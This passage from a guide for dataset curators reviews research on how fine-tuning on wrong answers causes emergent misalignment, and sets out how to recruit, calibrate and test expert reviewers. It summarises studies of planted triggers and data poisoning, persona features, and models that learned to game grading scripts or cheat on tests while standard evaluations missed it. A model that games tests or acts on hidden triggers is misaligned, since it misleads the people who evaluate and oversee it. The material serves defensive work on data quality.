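Their evidence against a single direction is strong. In Olmo, one of the open models, the directions from medical and financial training were similar, with cosines of 0.73 to 0.82, while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with cosines of −0.10 to 0.02. The Olmo model with bad medical training gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. When they removed its own misalignment direction, the rate fell to 1.3%. When they removed the code model's direction instead, the rate rose to 15.3%. Soligo and colleagues' shared direction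 may well exist among datasets of advice, but it does not extend to everything that causes misalignment.

Format accounts for much of the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment was much higher in the advice format, and the average drop from changing format was 52.5%. This may also help explain why code had the weakest effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

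The case against personas is less convincing. Li and colleagues told four original models to act evil and found that, on average, the harmfulness of their answers had almost no relation to distance. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply install an evil character. But the models differed widely. In Gemma, harm rose with distance (+0.69), while in Olmo it fell (−0.66), almost exactly as it did after fine-tuning (−0.65). Wang and colleagues' explanation also does not require a complete change of character, since they found several features at work, in a different mix for each dataset. A persona that is stronger in some contexts than in others would fit both sets of results. Dubiński and colleagues propose similar "conditional personas" to explain models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data.

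The difference between the two accounts matters little to a curator in practice. Under either one, a model trained on bad medical advice is most likely to do harm when someone asks it for advice, which is what most of its users will do.

Even training on correct answers can make a model answer similar questions badly. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on sound advice, such as telling researchers to keep their data so that others can reproduce the work. They then asked the models questions about privacy, for example what an app developer should do with users' personal data. At most 2.4% of the answers were misaligned before training, compared with 11.9% to 31.2% afterwards, depending on the model. The harm was narrow, and the models gave misaligned answers to the standard eight questions at most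 2% of the time. The original models had similar activations for the two kinds of question, so training on one also affected the other.

Bakman and colleagues found the same problem in Dolly, a dataset that employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand. Legal datasets seem likely to have it too. A model could learn the 21-day deposit deadline from an answer that is correct for California, then repeat it to a tenant in Virginia, where it is wrong.

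### Replications on newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it matters whether later models behave in the same way. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, offer the closest match to the example dataset, because they trained on medical, legal and security answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers, and a filter had removed the openly harmful ones. Each model saw 5,400 rows from one field. These are the resulting misalignment rates on the standard eight questions:

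| Model | Medicine | Law | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Models trained on good answers in the same fields never exceeded 0.5%. Vetter and colleagues also found persona features in all four models. Steering Gemma 3 with one feature, which responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, well above the rate from any fine-tuning. Steering with features picked at random from those that had risen after fine-tuning had almost no effect. The size of a feature's rise did not predict its effect, so the steering test is necessary.

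Schreiber and Goldstein got a much weaker result from insecure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then compared training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, while three others did in one run. Larger models were more susceptible.

These results seem to conflict with those of Vetter and colleagues, who saw strong effects in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. The most likely reason is the difference in training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42% misalignment after training on bad medical advice. The number of updates during training may also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein updated their models 43 times in one pass through the code, whereas Vetter and colleagues used smaller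 batches, which would give about 340 updates for the same number of rows.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the last aligned copy had already learned, on average, 93% of the insecure coding skill. The model first learns the errors in the field it is trained on, and the broader harm appears later, if at all. A developer could therefore stop training early enough to avoid the misalignment and still have a model that writes insecure code.

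Other newer models also show the effect. Dubiński and colleagues found it in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, though often only with prompts that resembled the training data. Li and colleagues found it in Gemma 3, Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo 3.1. The newest commercial model in this group is GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Results for small open models may not carry over to the much stronger models developers train now.

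Differences in answer length can make these measurements misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, and at first a few good answers seemed to reverse it almost immediately. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared. Anyone comparing a model trained on wrong rows with one trained on corrected rows needs to check for this, because a specialist's correction often adds a caveat that makes the answer longer.

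### Honest mistakes

Nearly all the evidence for emergent misalignment comes from deliberately wrong answers generated by a model, but most errors in a real dataset are honest mistakes. The engineer who gave the wrong acceptance rate for speculative decoding was not trying to mislead anyone, and neither is a California lawyer who approves the wrong deadline for Virginia.

The persona explanation gives some reason to expect honest errors to do less damage. In the example with two advisers, the malicious one gained weight because a careful adviser would almost never have given the wrong answer. But a careful lawyer who knows California law might easily say 21 days. If the probability of that answer is 0.05 for the careful adviser and still 0.1 for the malicious one, the same change in weights lowers the loss only from 3.0 to 2.6, so training pushes much less towards the malicious adviser. Honest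 errors also vary in direction, and some make an answer too cautious, while deliberately wrong answers tend to be harmful. The teaching control fits this reasoning, since an innocent explanation for the flawed code removed most of the effect.

In the most relevant experiment, reported in an appendix, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human errors, including 5,039 poor answers to maths questions and 6,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, a dataset of security flaws from public software. Programmers rarely write such flaws on purpose, so these are mostly honest mistakes. For comparison, they trained other models on good human answers and secure human code.

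Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but the human errors do not seem to have been the cause. Good human data had nearly the same effect as bad, and the toxic persona feature showed little activity. Misaligned answers appeared alongside incoherent ones, and models with less than 5% incoherent answers gave less than 1% misaligned answers. Many of the misaligned answers were more odd than malicious. For example, a model trained on harmless Python functions advised someone with a trespassing neighbour to ask politely, put up a sign and then urinate on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". Training on human answers that GPT-4o had lightly reworded reduced both misalignment and incoherence, which suggests that the unfamiliar style of the human text had contributed to them.

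This is only partly reassuring. The models began to lose coherence after five to ten training steps, so those that stayed coherent may have had too little training to absorb the errors. Wang and colleagues do not rule out emergent misalignment from human data, especially if the data is more clearly malicious. They also found that harmless human data could make an existing problem worse. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and fine-tuning it on ordinary human datasets increased that rate up to threefold.

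Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the text that most strongly activated the harmful persona features, and found villains from fiction, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. They turned the best matches into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human text almost unchanged, and fine-tuned three models on them. The models either stayed aligned or became incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

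Vetter and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on 1,000 of these pairs raised the misalignment rate of Gemma 3 to 10.4%, with incoherence just under 10%. Pairs inspired by random pages raised it to only 4.0%. The content of the pages mattered, but only after a model had rewritten it as an assistant's answer. They can't say whether the format or the model's phrasing made the difference, and they know of no case in which fine-tuning on human data caused emergent misalignment.

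However, villain stories differ from expert mistakes, and a blog post with a question attached reads differently from a doctor's answer to a patient. Contractors write their answers as an assistant's replies, so the format is closer to that of the synthetic pairs. If format is what matters, human authorship protects less than these results suggest.

A better test would start with rows in which an audit had found honest errors. One model would train on those errors, another on the corrected answers, and a third on deliberately wrong answers to the same questions. Before training, the same language model would reword all three sets to similar style and length, so that only the content differed. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Vetter and colleagues ran this comparison. Honest expert errors might therefore cause broad misalignment, but only the damage within the field has been demonstrated. The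 harmful datasets also consisted mostly or entirely of wrong answers, whereas only 5% of the rows in the example dataset are wrong.

Some rows in a real dataset do resemble the ones in the experiments. A contractor who picks the worst answer as sabotage introduces errors deliberately, while a specialist who approves a chatbot's faulty draft unintentionally passes on errors in the model's own phrasing. If curators record who or what drafted each row, they can check these rows first.

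## How many wrong answers a dataset can hold

To learn whether a 5% error rate is acceptable, a curator needs experiments that mix correct and incorrect rows in known proportions. A few researchers have run such experiments. The target for remaining errors has to be low enough to limit both wrong answers within the field and harmful behaviour outside it, which appear at different error rates.

### Worse answers within the field

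Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000-row datasets in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the rows were wrong. The datasets covered code, finance, health and law. Obvious and subtle errors were tested in separate runs, except in code, which had only obvious errors. Another language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to new questions in the same field, on a scale from "excellent" to "dangerous".

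Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a company that sells data services and gains when customers worry about data quality. They also contradict themselves. In the abstract, they say that 10% to 25% wrong data will "dramatically degrade" performance in the field, but in the results section they call the effects of the same amounts insignificant. Their tables are a better guide. This is the share of answers graded poor or dangerous, taken from the subtle-error runs for finance, health and law:

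| Wrong rows in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 67% | 84% | 85% |
| 75% | 29% | 6% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wrong answers did no dramatic damage when they made up 10% or 25% of the training data. The share of legal questions graded "excellent" fell from 78% for untuned GPT-4o to 9% for the model trained on 10% subtly wrong answers, but errors can explain little of that drop, because the model trained on 50% wrong answers still scored 6%. Fine-tuning itself probably caused most of it, perhaps because the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own. Ouyang and colleagues can't settle this because they never trained a model on correct answers alone. The point they plot as "100% correct" is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

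The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. The subtle-error runs for finance and health have only about 50 graded answers each, and a model that answers badly 5% of the time would still give no bad answers in about one run out of 13. The researchers also ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word, so a mistake that users would see one time in five might never appear in the test.

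Finance models trained on 75% wrong answers gave bad answers 58% of the time when the errors were obvious and 6% when they were subtle. Either subtle errors do much less damage or the grader missed many of them, and nobody measured its detection rate. In their methods section, Ouyang and colleagues say three experts labelled the training rows, but in their limitations section they credit OpenAI. OpenAI is more likely, since Wang and colleagues there had built matching datasets, which also had no subtle set for code.

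An experiment with a much simpler model shows more clearly how the type of error matters. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) used 2,818 labelled rows to train a model to sort short texts into 12 topics. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing them with the topic most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, nearly as much as 40% random errors did (8.7 points). These are single runs, but the result makes sense. Random errors at 20% are spread over 11 wrong topics, under 2% each, so the correct label easily outnumbers any one of them, while the confusable errors for a given topic all fall on the same wrong one.

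Subtle expert errors are more like the confusable kind. Suppose 20 of the 3,000 legal rows in the example dataset concern security deposits in Virginia, and 15 of them give California's 21-day deadline because the same Californian lawyer approved them. Those 15 rows are 0.5% of the legal data but 75% of the rows on Virginia deposits. The model will probably get the deadline wrong even if the other 2,980 rows are correct. For harm within the field, the error rate on each topic matters more than the average, and no study has found a per-topic rate below which errors do no damage.

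### Harmful behaviour outside the field

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o models on 6,000-row datasets with different proportions of correct and incorrect answers, then tested the models on their 44 prompts. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 rows) were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers (4,500 rows) were insecure.

The toxic persona feature, the strongest internal driver of misalignment, rose much earlier. It had increased substantially in both fields when only 5% of the rows were wrong and the misalignment rate was still zero. A rise in the feature is not itself a harm, but it matters partly because the 44 prompts can miss harm, as they did with the o3-mini model that learned to cheat on programming tests. When Wang and colleagues taught GPT-4o to cheat in a similar way, it too scored 0% while becoming more deceptive, but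 the rise in its persona feature gave a warning.

They also ran a broader set of tests on the code mixtures and found that, as the share of insecure code grew, the model began writing insecure code before any other measure rose above normal. Schreiber and Goldstein saw the same order during training. A dataset clean enough to keep answers sound within the field will therefore usually be clean enough to avoid obvious misalignment too.

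Ouyang and colleagues found misalignment only at higher error rates. With subtle errors, their finance models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 38.9% of the time when 90% of the training answers were wrong, 5.0% when 75% were wrong, and never when 50% or fewer were wrong. Their legal models gave harmful answers 46.5% of the time at the 90% error rate and never at 75%, and their code models never gave any. The health figures, which would compare directly with Wang and colleagues' 25%, are missing because the paper prints the finance table again in their place. The smallest nonzero rate in these tables is 2.3%, which matches one harmful answer to 44 prompts, so the tests may have missed rarer harm.

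All these tests used ordinary prompts, which can miss much of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat data. On the eight standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training rows were insecure code. But when the prompt also asked for each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, 20% insecure code was enough to produce rates of 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code.

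In another experiment, the bad rows were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 was more susceptible. According to the paper's appendix, at 10% poisonous recipes it also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, although the main text reports none. If the appendix is right, 10% was enough to cause such answers in one model with one kind of data, well below the 25% that Wang and colleagues found for health.

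### Share or number

A curator who finds 300 wrong rows might try to dilute them by adding thousands of good ones. This should help if the damage depends on the share of rows that are wrong, but not if it depends on the number.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 rows of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers became misaligned. They then trained it on random samples of the same rows. A 5% sample (about 295 rows) produced as much misalignment as the full set or slightly more, while a 1% sample (59 rows) had little effect.

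By contrast, the 5% mixtures in Wang and colleagues' experiment had 300 wrong rows and produced no measurable misalignment. The comparison is rough because the models, fields and training settings differed. The most obvious difference, though, is that those mixtures also had 5,700 correct rows, whereas OLMo was trained only on bad advice. A few hundred wrong rows are enough to misalign a model when no other rows contradict them, but correct answers to similar questions seem to reduce the effect.

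Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, got the opposite result for a planted trigger, a phrase that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears in a prompt. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in a small number of documents in which gibberish followed the phrase. About 250 documents were enough to plant the trigger at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One hundred documents were too few. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

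These findings are compatible if the damage depends on whether clean rows contradict the bad ones. Training on a correct answer about nosebleeds makes the model less likely to give a wrong one, but adding ordinary text doesn't teach it how to respond to a strange phrase that appears only in the poisoned documents. On this reading, the share of wrong rows among similar rows determines the damage from most errors, but the number of wrong rows matters more when they have a distinguishing mark that the correct ones lack.

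Adding unrelated good data does little to offset the harm from wrong answers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, with and without added chat data. The chat data sometimes made badly misaligned answers slightly rarer but never eliminated them. How often they appeared depended far more on the kind of bad advice than on the added chat data.

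### When correct rows strengthen the effect

Adding good rows can even strengthen the effect of bad ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 rows contained numbers and no German. A fresh copy trained on these rows alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, a new copy trained on the combined data answered 72% of conversational questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

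Longer training does not explain this. The 5,000 rows alone still produced no German when repeated for as many steps, and twenty times as many such rows produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 rows, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the rows were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were poisoned.

A second experiment is closer to a curator's problem. Each training set had 970 rows. In the poisoned rows, the assistant was told that its only goal was to pass the grading script, and it gamed the grading criterion on a small task. In the clean rows, it answered similar tasks honestly under an ordinary instruction. Under the grading instruction, 4.3% of the model's answers were misaligned before training, 6.7% after training on only poisoned rows, and 15.7% after training on a set with 20% poisoned rows (194 rows). With that 20% mix, the rate under the ordinary instruction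 stayed at 4.5%, so a standard test would have missed the increase.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a method that fits a weight to each feature of the data and penalises large weights. In the German experiment, either the task of continuing a list or the name Michael could explain the German in each poisoned row. The task fills nearly the whole row, so a small weight on it fits the data as well as a large weight on the name. The penalty favours the small weight, so the model ties German to number lists, which never come up in ordinary conversation. The clean rows contain the same task without the German influence, which rules out the task as the cause and shifts the weight to the name.

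In the equation for this account, *p* is the number of poisoned rows, *n* is the number of clean rows, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly the penalty resists putting weight on the task and on the trigger. The share of the trait that appears when a conversation contains the trigger is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)).

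Clarke and colleagues illustrate it with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. The share is 3% with 5,000 poisoned rows and no clean ones, but 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean rows. With 100,000 unrelated rows, *q* is 0 and the share is again 3%. The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. In the grading experiment, however, general instructions still raised misalignment to 9.7%.

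The equation is only rough and can't explain, for example, why 50,000 poisoned rows taught another small model to answer in German without any clean data. The researchers made the poisoned rows themselves and tested only two small language models, so nobody knows how often this happens by accident in commercial datasets. The effect does require a mark that separates the bad rows from the good ones, and the German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names.

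Honest expert mistakes have no planted trigger, but they can share a recognizable feature by accident. For example, one contractor may open every request with the same phrase, or one drafting model may use its own template. If that source also makes most of the errors, good rows from the other sources provide the contrast that Clarke and colleagues describe. Correcting or deleting the wrong rows removes the problem, but adding more good rows from the other sources might not.

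### A target for the example dataset

The example dataset is 5% wrong overall and 10% wrong in code, but being below 25% for health advice and 75% for code is not enough to pass it. Each figure is only a share at which one team's test of one model rose above zero, and Wang and colleagues say that theirs is not a lower bound. The figures also don't transfer between fields or models. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice produced 21.7% misaligned answers, while risky financial advice produced 13.9% and dangerous sports advice 6.4%, although the sports advice was the most openly harmful. Insecure code produced almost none, so for that model even a dataset made up entirely of insecure code would pass the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also warns that a reported rate depends on the dataset, the model and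 the training set-up.

In the example dataset, obvious misalignment on ordinary prompts is unlikely but possible. The main concern is the 300 insecure code rows, which are 3% of the dataset and 10% of the code. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures all the code was insecure, so a request for code reliably predicted bad behaviour. Here 90% of the code rows are secure, which should weaken that link. The risk would be higher if most of the 300 rows came from one contractor with a recognisable template, since 194 marked rows were enough in the grading experiment.

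The target error rate should apply to each field separately. After ordinary review and correction, the remaining error rate is 1.2% in medicine, 2.4% in law and 6% in code. The average is 3%, so the dataset as a whole would meet a limit of 5%, the rate at which the persona feature rose, even though its code would not.

A 5% limit on wrong rows is still far too lax when the concern is harm within the field. Suppose, as a rough assumption, that the model repeats errors at the rate they occur in its training data. A legal model trained on rows that are 2.4% wrong would then give 240 wrong answers to every 10,000 questions from tenants. If the developer can tolerate 50 wrong answers, the target is 0.5%, or 15 wrong rows among the 3,000. The curator would have to find and fix 105 of the 120 legal errors, but the ordinary reviewers find only 48.

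## Choosing reviewers and measuring what they miss

Catching 105 of the 120 legal errors in the example dataset requires a detection rate of 87.5%. A curator can't tell from reviewers' CVs whether they catch 90% of errors or 30%. To find out, the curator matches reviewers to subfields, writes a guideline, calibrates everyone on rows with known verdicts, and hides known errors among the ordinary rows. The results give a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each field and each kind of error, and the curator uses those rates to decide which rows each reviewer may approve.

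### Matching reviewers to subfields

GPQA, a test from 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not give away the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, even with free use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later identified. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so if people guess whenever they don't know, the outsiders knew the answer to about 12% of the questions and the specialists to about 53%.

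The gap between specialists and outsiders is probably narrower on ordinary training rows, because GPQA's writers tried to make questions that web searches couldn't answer. The gap on GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, isn't separate evidence. Its makers kept only questions that both specialists got right and most outsiders got wrong, which guarantees a large gap. Still, half an hour with a search engine clearly doesn't make a good scientist a specialist in another field. And since the specialists got a third of the questions wrong, a single specialist's verdict on a hard row isn't conclusive either.

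Each row needs a label for its subfield (and its jurisdiction, for law) before anyone reviews it, so that a row on Virginia tenancy deposits goes to someone who handles Virginia tenancies. Reviewers need a test of skill as well as a licence check. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level tasks, required candidates to have three years of experience, gave them an exam in their field and a trial task under the real instructions, and excluded those who did badly. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a similar test for science and business, also set an entry exam, and it limited each expert to five tasks. The limit was meant to increase variety, but it also reduces the number of rows that one person's misconception can affect.

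*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion. Physicians who graded within their own specialty disagreed with colleagues about as often as those who graded outside it. This appears to count against matching reviewers to material in their specialty, but the study measured disagreement rather than missed errors. The data also didn't list anyone's specialty, so the researchers inferred it from the cases each physician had graded, and they warn that they could have missed a real effect.

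### Writing the guideline

The guideline defines what counts as an error, which sources settle a doubt, and when to pass a row to someone else. It also has to tell reviewers what they are looking for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of Java code for registering users of a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. The program could write a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. Each developer received one of four sets of instructions:

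| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Many of the developers evidently knew enough to find the flaws but weren't looking for them. One who missed the logged password said they had been concentrating on structure and readability. The checklists made no significant difference, not even the short one, which included only items relevant to the code. The developers were volunteers working for a $5 donation to charity, so the exact rates may not carry over to paid reviewers. Still, a guideline for code-security rows should say that the review is about security, and it probably doesn't need 22 items.

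A guideline should also let reviewers return a row that lacks necessary information. The HealthBench physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the question was ambiguous or left out context, while genuine medical uncertainty did not change the odds. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a curator can fix it, for example by adding the tenant's state or the patient's age.

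### Calibrating on reference items

Reference items are rows for which specialists have already settled the correct verdict. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes one way to produce them, in which a pool of experts applies the guideline to varied answers and a senior expert settles each disagreement. If experts keep disagreeing about the same rule, the organisers treat it as ambiguous and rewrite it.

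The reference items should include many edge cases, because experts rarely disagree about clear-cut ones. In HealthBench, physicians split on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half of the grades were passes, but on only 1.9% of cases where nearly all were. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a nearly unanimous group can't contain many splits, but Borgohain and Mariathas still found an effect, though a smaller one, after correcting for this.

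Too much calibration can erase real differences between reviewers. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners grade Thai bar-exam essays without calibrating them on each other, to preserve differences in how they interpret the law. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, calibrated its annotators but did not aim to make them agree on ambiguous cases, and it excluded the calibration items from its agreement figures. A curator can calibrate reviewers and still preserve real disagreement by having them record independent verdicts before any discussion, and by marking a row as disputed if the discussion doesn't settle it.

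Even well-chosen specialists disagree considerably. The PRBench experts' kappa was 0.589, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two physicians who graded 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reached 0.512. The original HealthBench physicians' 22.5% disagreement rate is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did that at random would disagree on only 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

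Experts from the same field agreed closely in ProfBench, with a kappa of 0.912 on 1,127 yes-or-no judgements, but they were answering narrower questions. For one criterion, they judged whether an answer states that breaking a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Two finance graduates can agree that the statement is there without considering whether it is true. Reviewers had also marked 41.4% of the experts' draft criteria as needing improvement, which would have removed some of the vague wording that people disagree about.

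### Agreement and correctness

Two ordinary reviewers from the example dataset would agree on 94% of rows, because most rows are correct and both would approve nearly all of those. But if each independently misses 60% of the wrong rows, both would miss the same 36% (0.6 × 0.6), or 180 out of 500.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement that arises because both reviewers miss the same errors. If the two reviewers each catch 40% of the errors and miss them independently, together they catch 64%, and their kappa is 0.18. If they always catch the same 40%, and their false alarms are still independent, together they catch only 40%, but their kappa rises to 0.50. A curator who picked the pair with the higher kappa would therefore pick the pair that catches fewer errors.

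Scoring reviewers against their colleagues has the same weakness. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared each of three senior physicians with the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. This is a reasonable way to spot a careless reviewer, but it counts a mistake as correct when all three make it.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found many label errors in datasets with respectable annotator agreement. They sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets whose labels recorded whether a short text was consistent with its source. Three of the datasets had reported agreement of about 0.7 on kappa or a similar scale, and 17%, 21% and 8% of their sampled labels were wrong. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers rechecked a label only when language models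 disagreed with it. They also paid crowd workers to relabel some examples, with three workers per example. Of the texts that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

Two of the paper's authors served as its experts. They agreed on 75.7% of the examples they rechecked, and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. In 69.3% of the changes, the label went from consistent to inconsistent, because one expert had noticed a problem the other had missed. Discussion gives the one person who noticed a problem a chance to explain it, when a majority vote could easily overrule them.

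### Seeding known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the curator hides among the rows to see how often reviewers catch it. Suppose the curator plants 100 and the reviewers flag 40. The estimated detection rate is 40%, but another 100 seeds would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the plausible range:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

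Here *p* is 0.4, *n* is 100, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, so the range is about 31% to 50%. If the reviewers have caught 200 real errors, the dataset contained between roughly 400 and 650 wrong rows.

Splitting the same 100 seeds among three fields makes the estimates much less precise. If reviewers catch 13 of 33 legal seeds, the estimated catch rate for law ranges from 25% to 56%. A useful estimate for each field requires about 100 seeds per field, and halving the width of a range requires about four times as many.

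Measuring the false alarm rate requires rows that specialists have confirmed as correct. If reviewers wrongly flag 4 of 200 such rows, the estimate is 2%, with a range of about 0.8% to 5%. Across the 9,500 correct rows in the example, that could mean 75 to 480 false alarms. The curator also needs a private list of every seeded error so that all of them can be removed before training.

The mix of seeded errors can change the result as much as the choice of reviewers. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 developers one of two versions of Java code for managing staff holidays. One version put user input straight into a database query, a textbook flaw called SQL injection. The other accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which let users benefit unfairly. Both flaws come from failing to check the input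 and have similar fixes, but 52 of 80 developers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw.

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of familiar errors and 10% of unfamiliar ones, and real errors are split evenly between the two kinds. The reviewers then catch 40% of real errors. If four-fifths of the errors planted to test them are familiar, the measured rate will be 58%. The curator should calculate a rate for each kind of error, then weight those rates by how common each kind is among the real errors that specialists have found.

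Seeded errors tend to be easier to spot than natural ones. People who write them choose mistakes they already know about, while natural errors are ones the author missed. A careless edit can also give a seeded error away, for example by changing a dose in one sentence but not in the next. And seeded errors have to be indisputably wrong, which excludes many of the cases that reviewers find hardest. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers judged legal work that models had written at deliberately different levels of quality. The paper cautions that these constructed differences may not resemble the natural ones in human work.

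The best seeds are modeled on errors that specialists have already found in similar data. A legal seed might change Virginia's 45-day deposit deadline to California's 21 days, and a security seed might replace Python's `secrets` module with `random`. Each seed should contain a single mistake, with every later sentence and calculation adjusted to match it. A specialist in the subfield then confirms that the planted mistake is wrong and that the row contains no other mistakes.

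For the registration code in their code-review study, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues chose flaws from a public list of common security risks. They asked two security engineers to review the code without telling them what was wrong with it, and each found both flaws. The team then used thirteen pilot reviews to remove accidental flaws and check how often people found the planted ones.

Reviewers should know that some errors are seeded, but not when. In the holiday experiment, 80 developers missed the flaw, and 20 of them found it after the researchers told them the code contained one. Reviewers who recognise a test batch will probably look harder too, so seeded errors should go in ordinary batches, at about the rate of real errors. Once a specialist audit has found some natural errors, the curator can check whether reviewers caught those as often as the seeded ones.

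### Several reviewers on the same row

If one reviewer catches 40% of errors, a curator might assign three. The benefit depends on how the curator combines their verdicts. Suppose the three work independently. The chance that at least one of them flags a wrong row is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%. Applied to the whole example dataset:

| Flag a row if | Wrong rows caught | Correct rows flagged |
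|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone, flags it | 200 (40%) | 190 (2%) |
| At least two of three flag it | 176 (35%) | 11 (0.1%) |
| Any of three flags it | 392 (78%) | 559 (5.9%) |

Majority voting among these reviewers catches fewer errors than one of them working alone, because each reviewer misses a wrong row 60% of the time. Voting helps when each voter is more likely than not to be right about a row. Accepting a flag from any one reviewer nearly doubles the number of errors caught, but someone then has to sort through 951 flags, most of them false.

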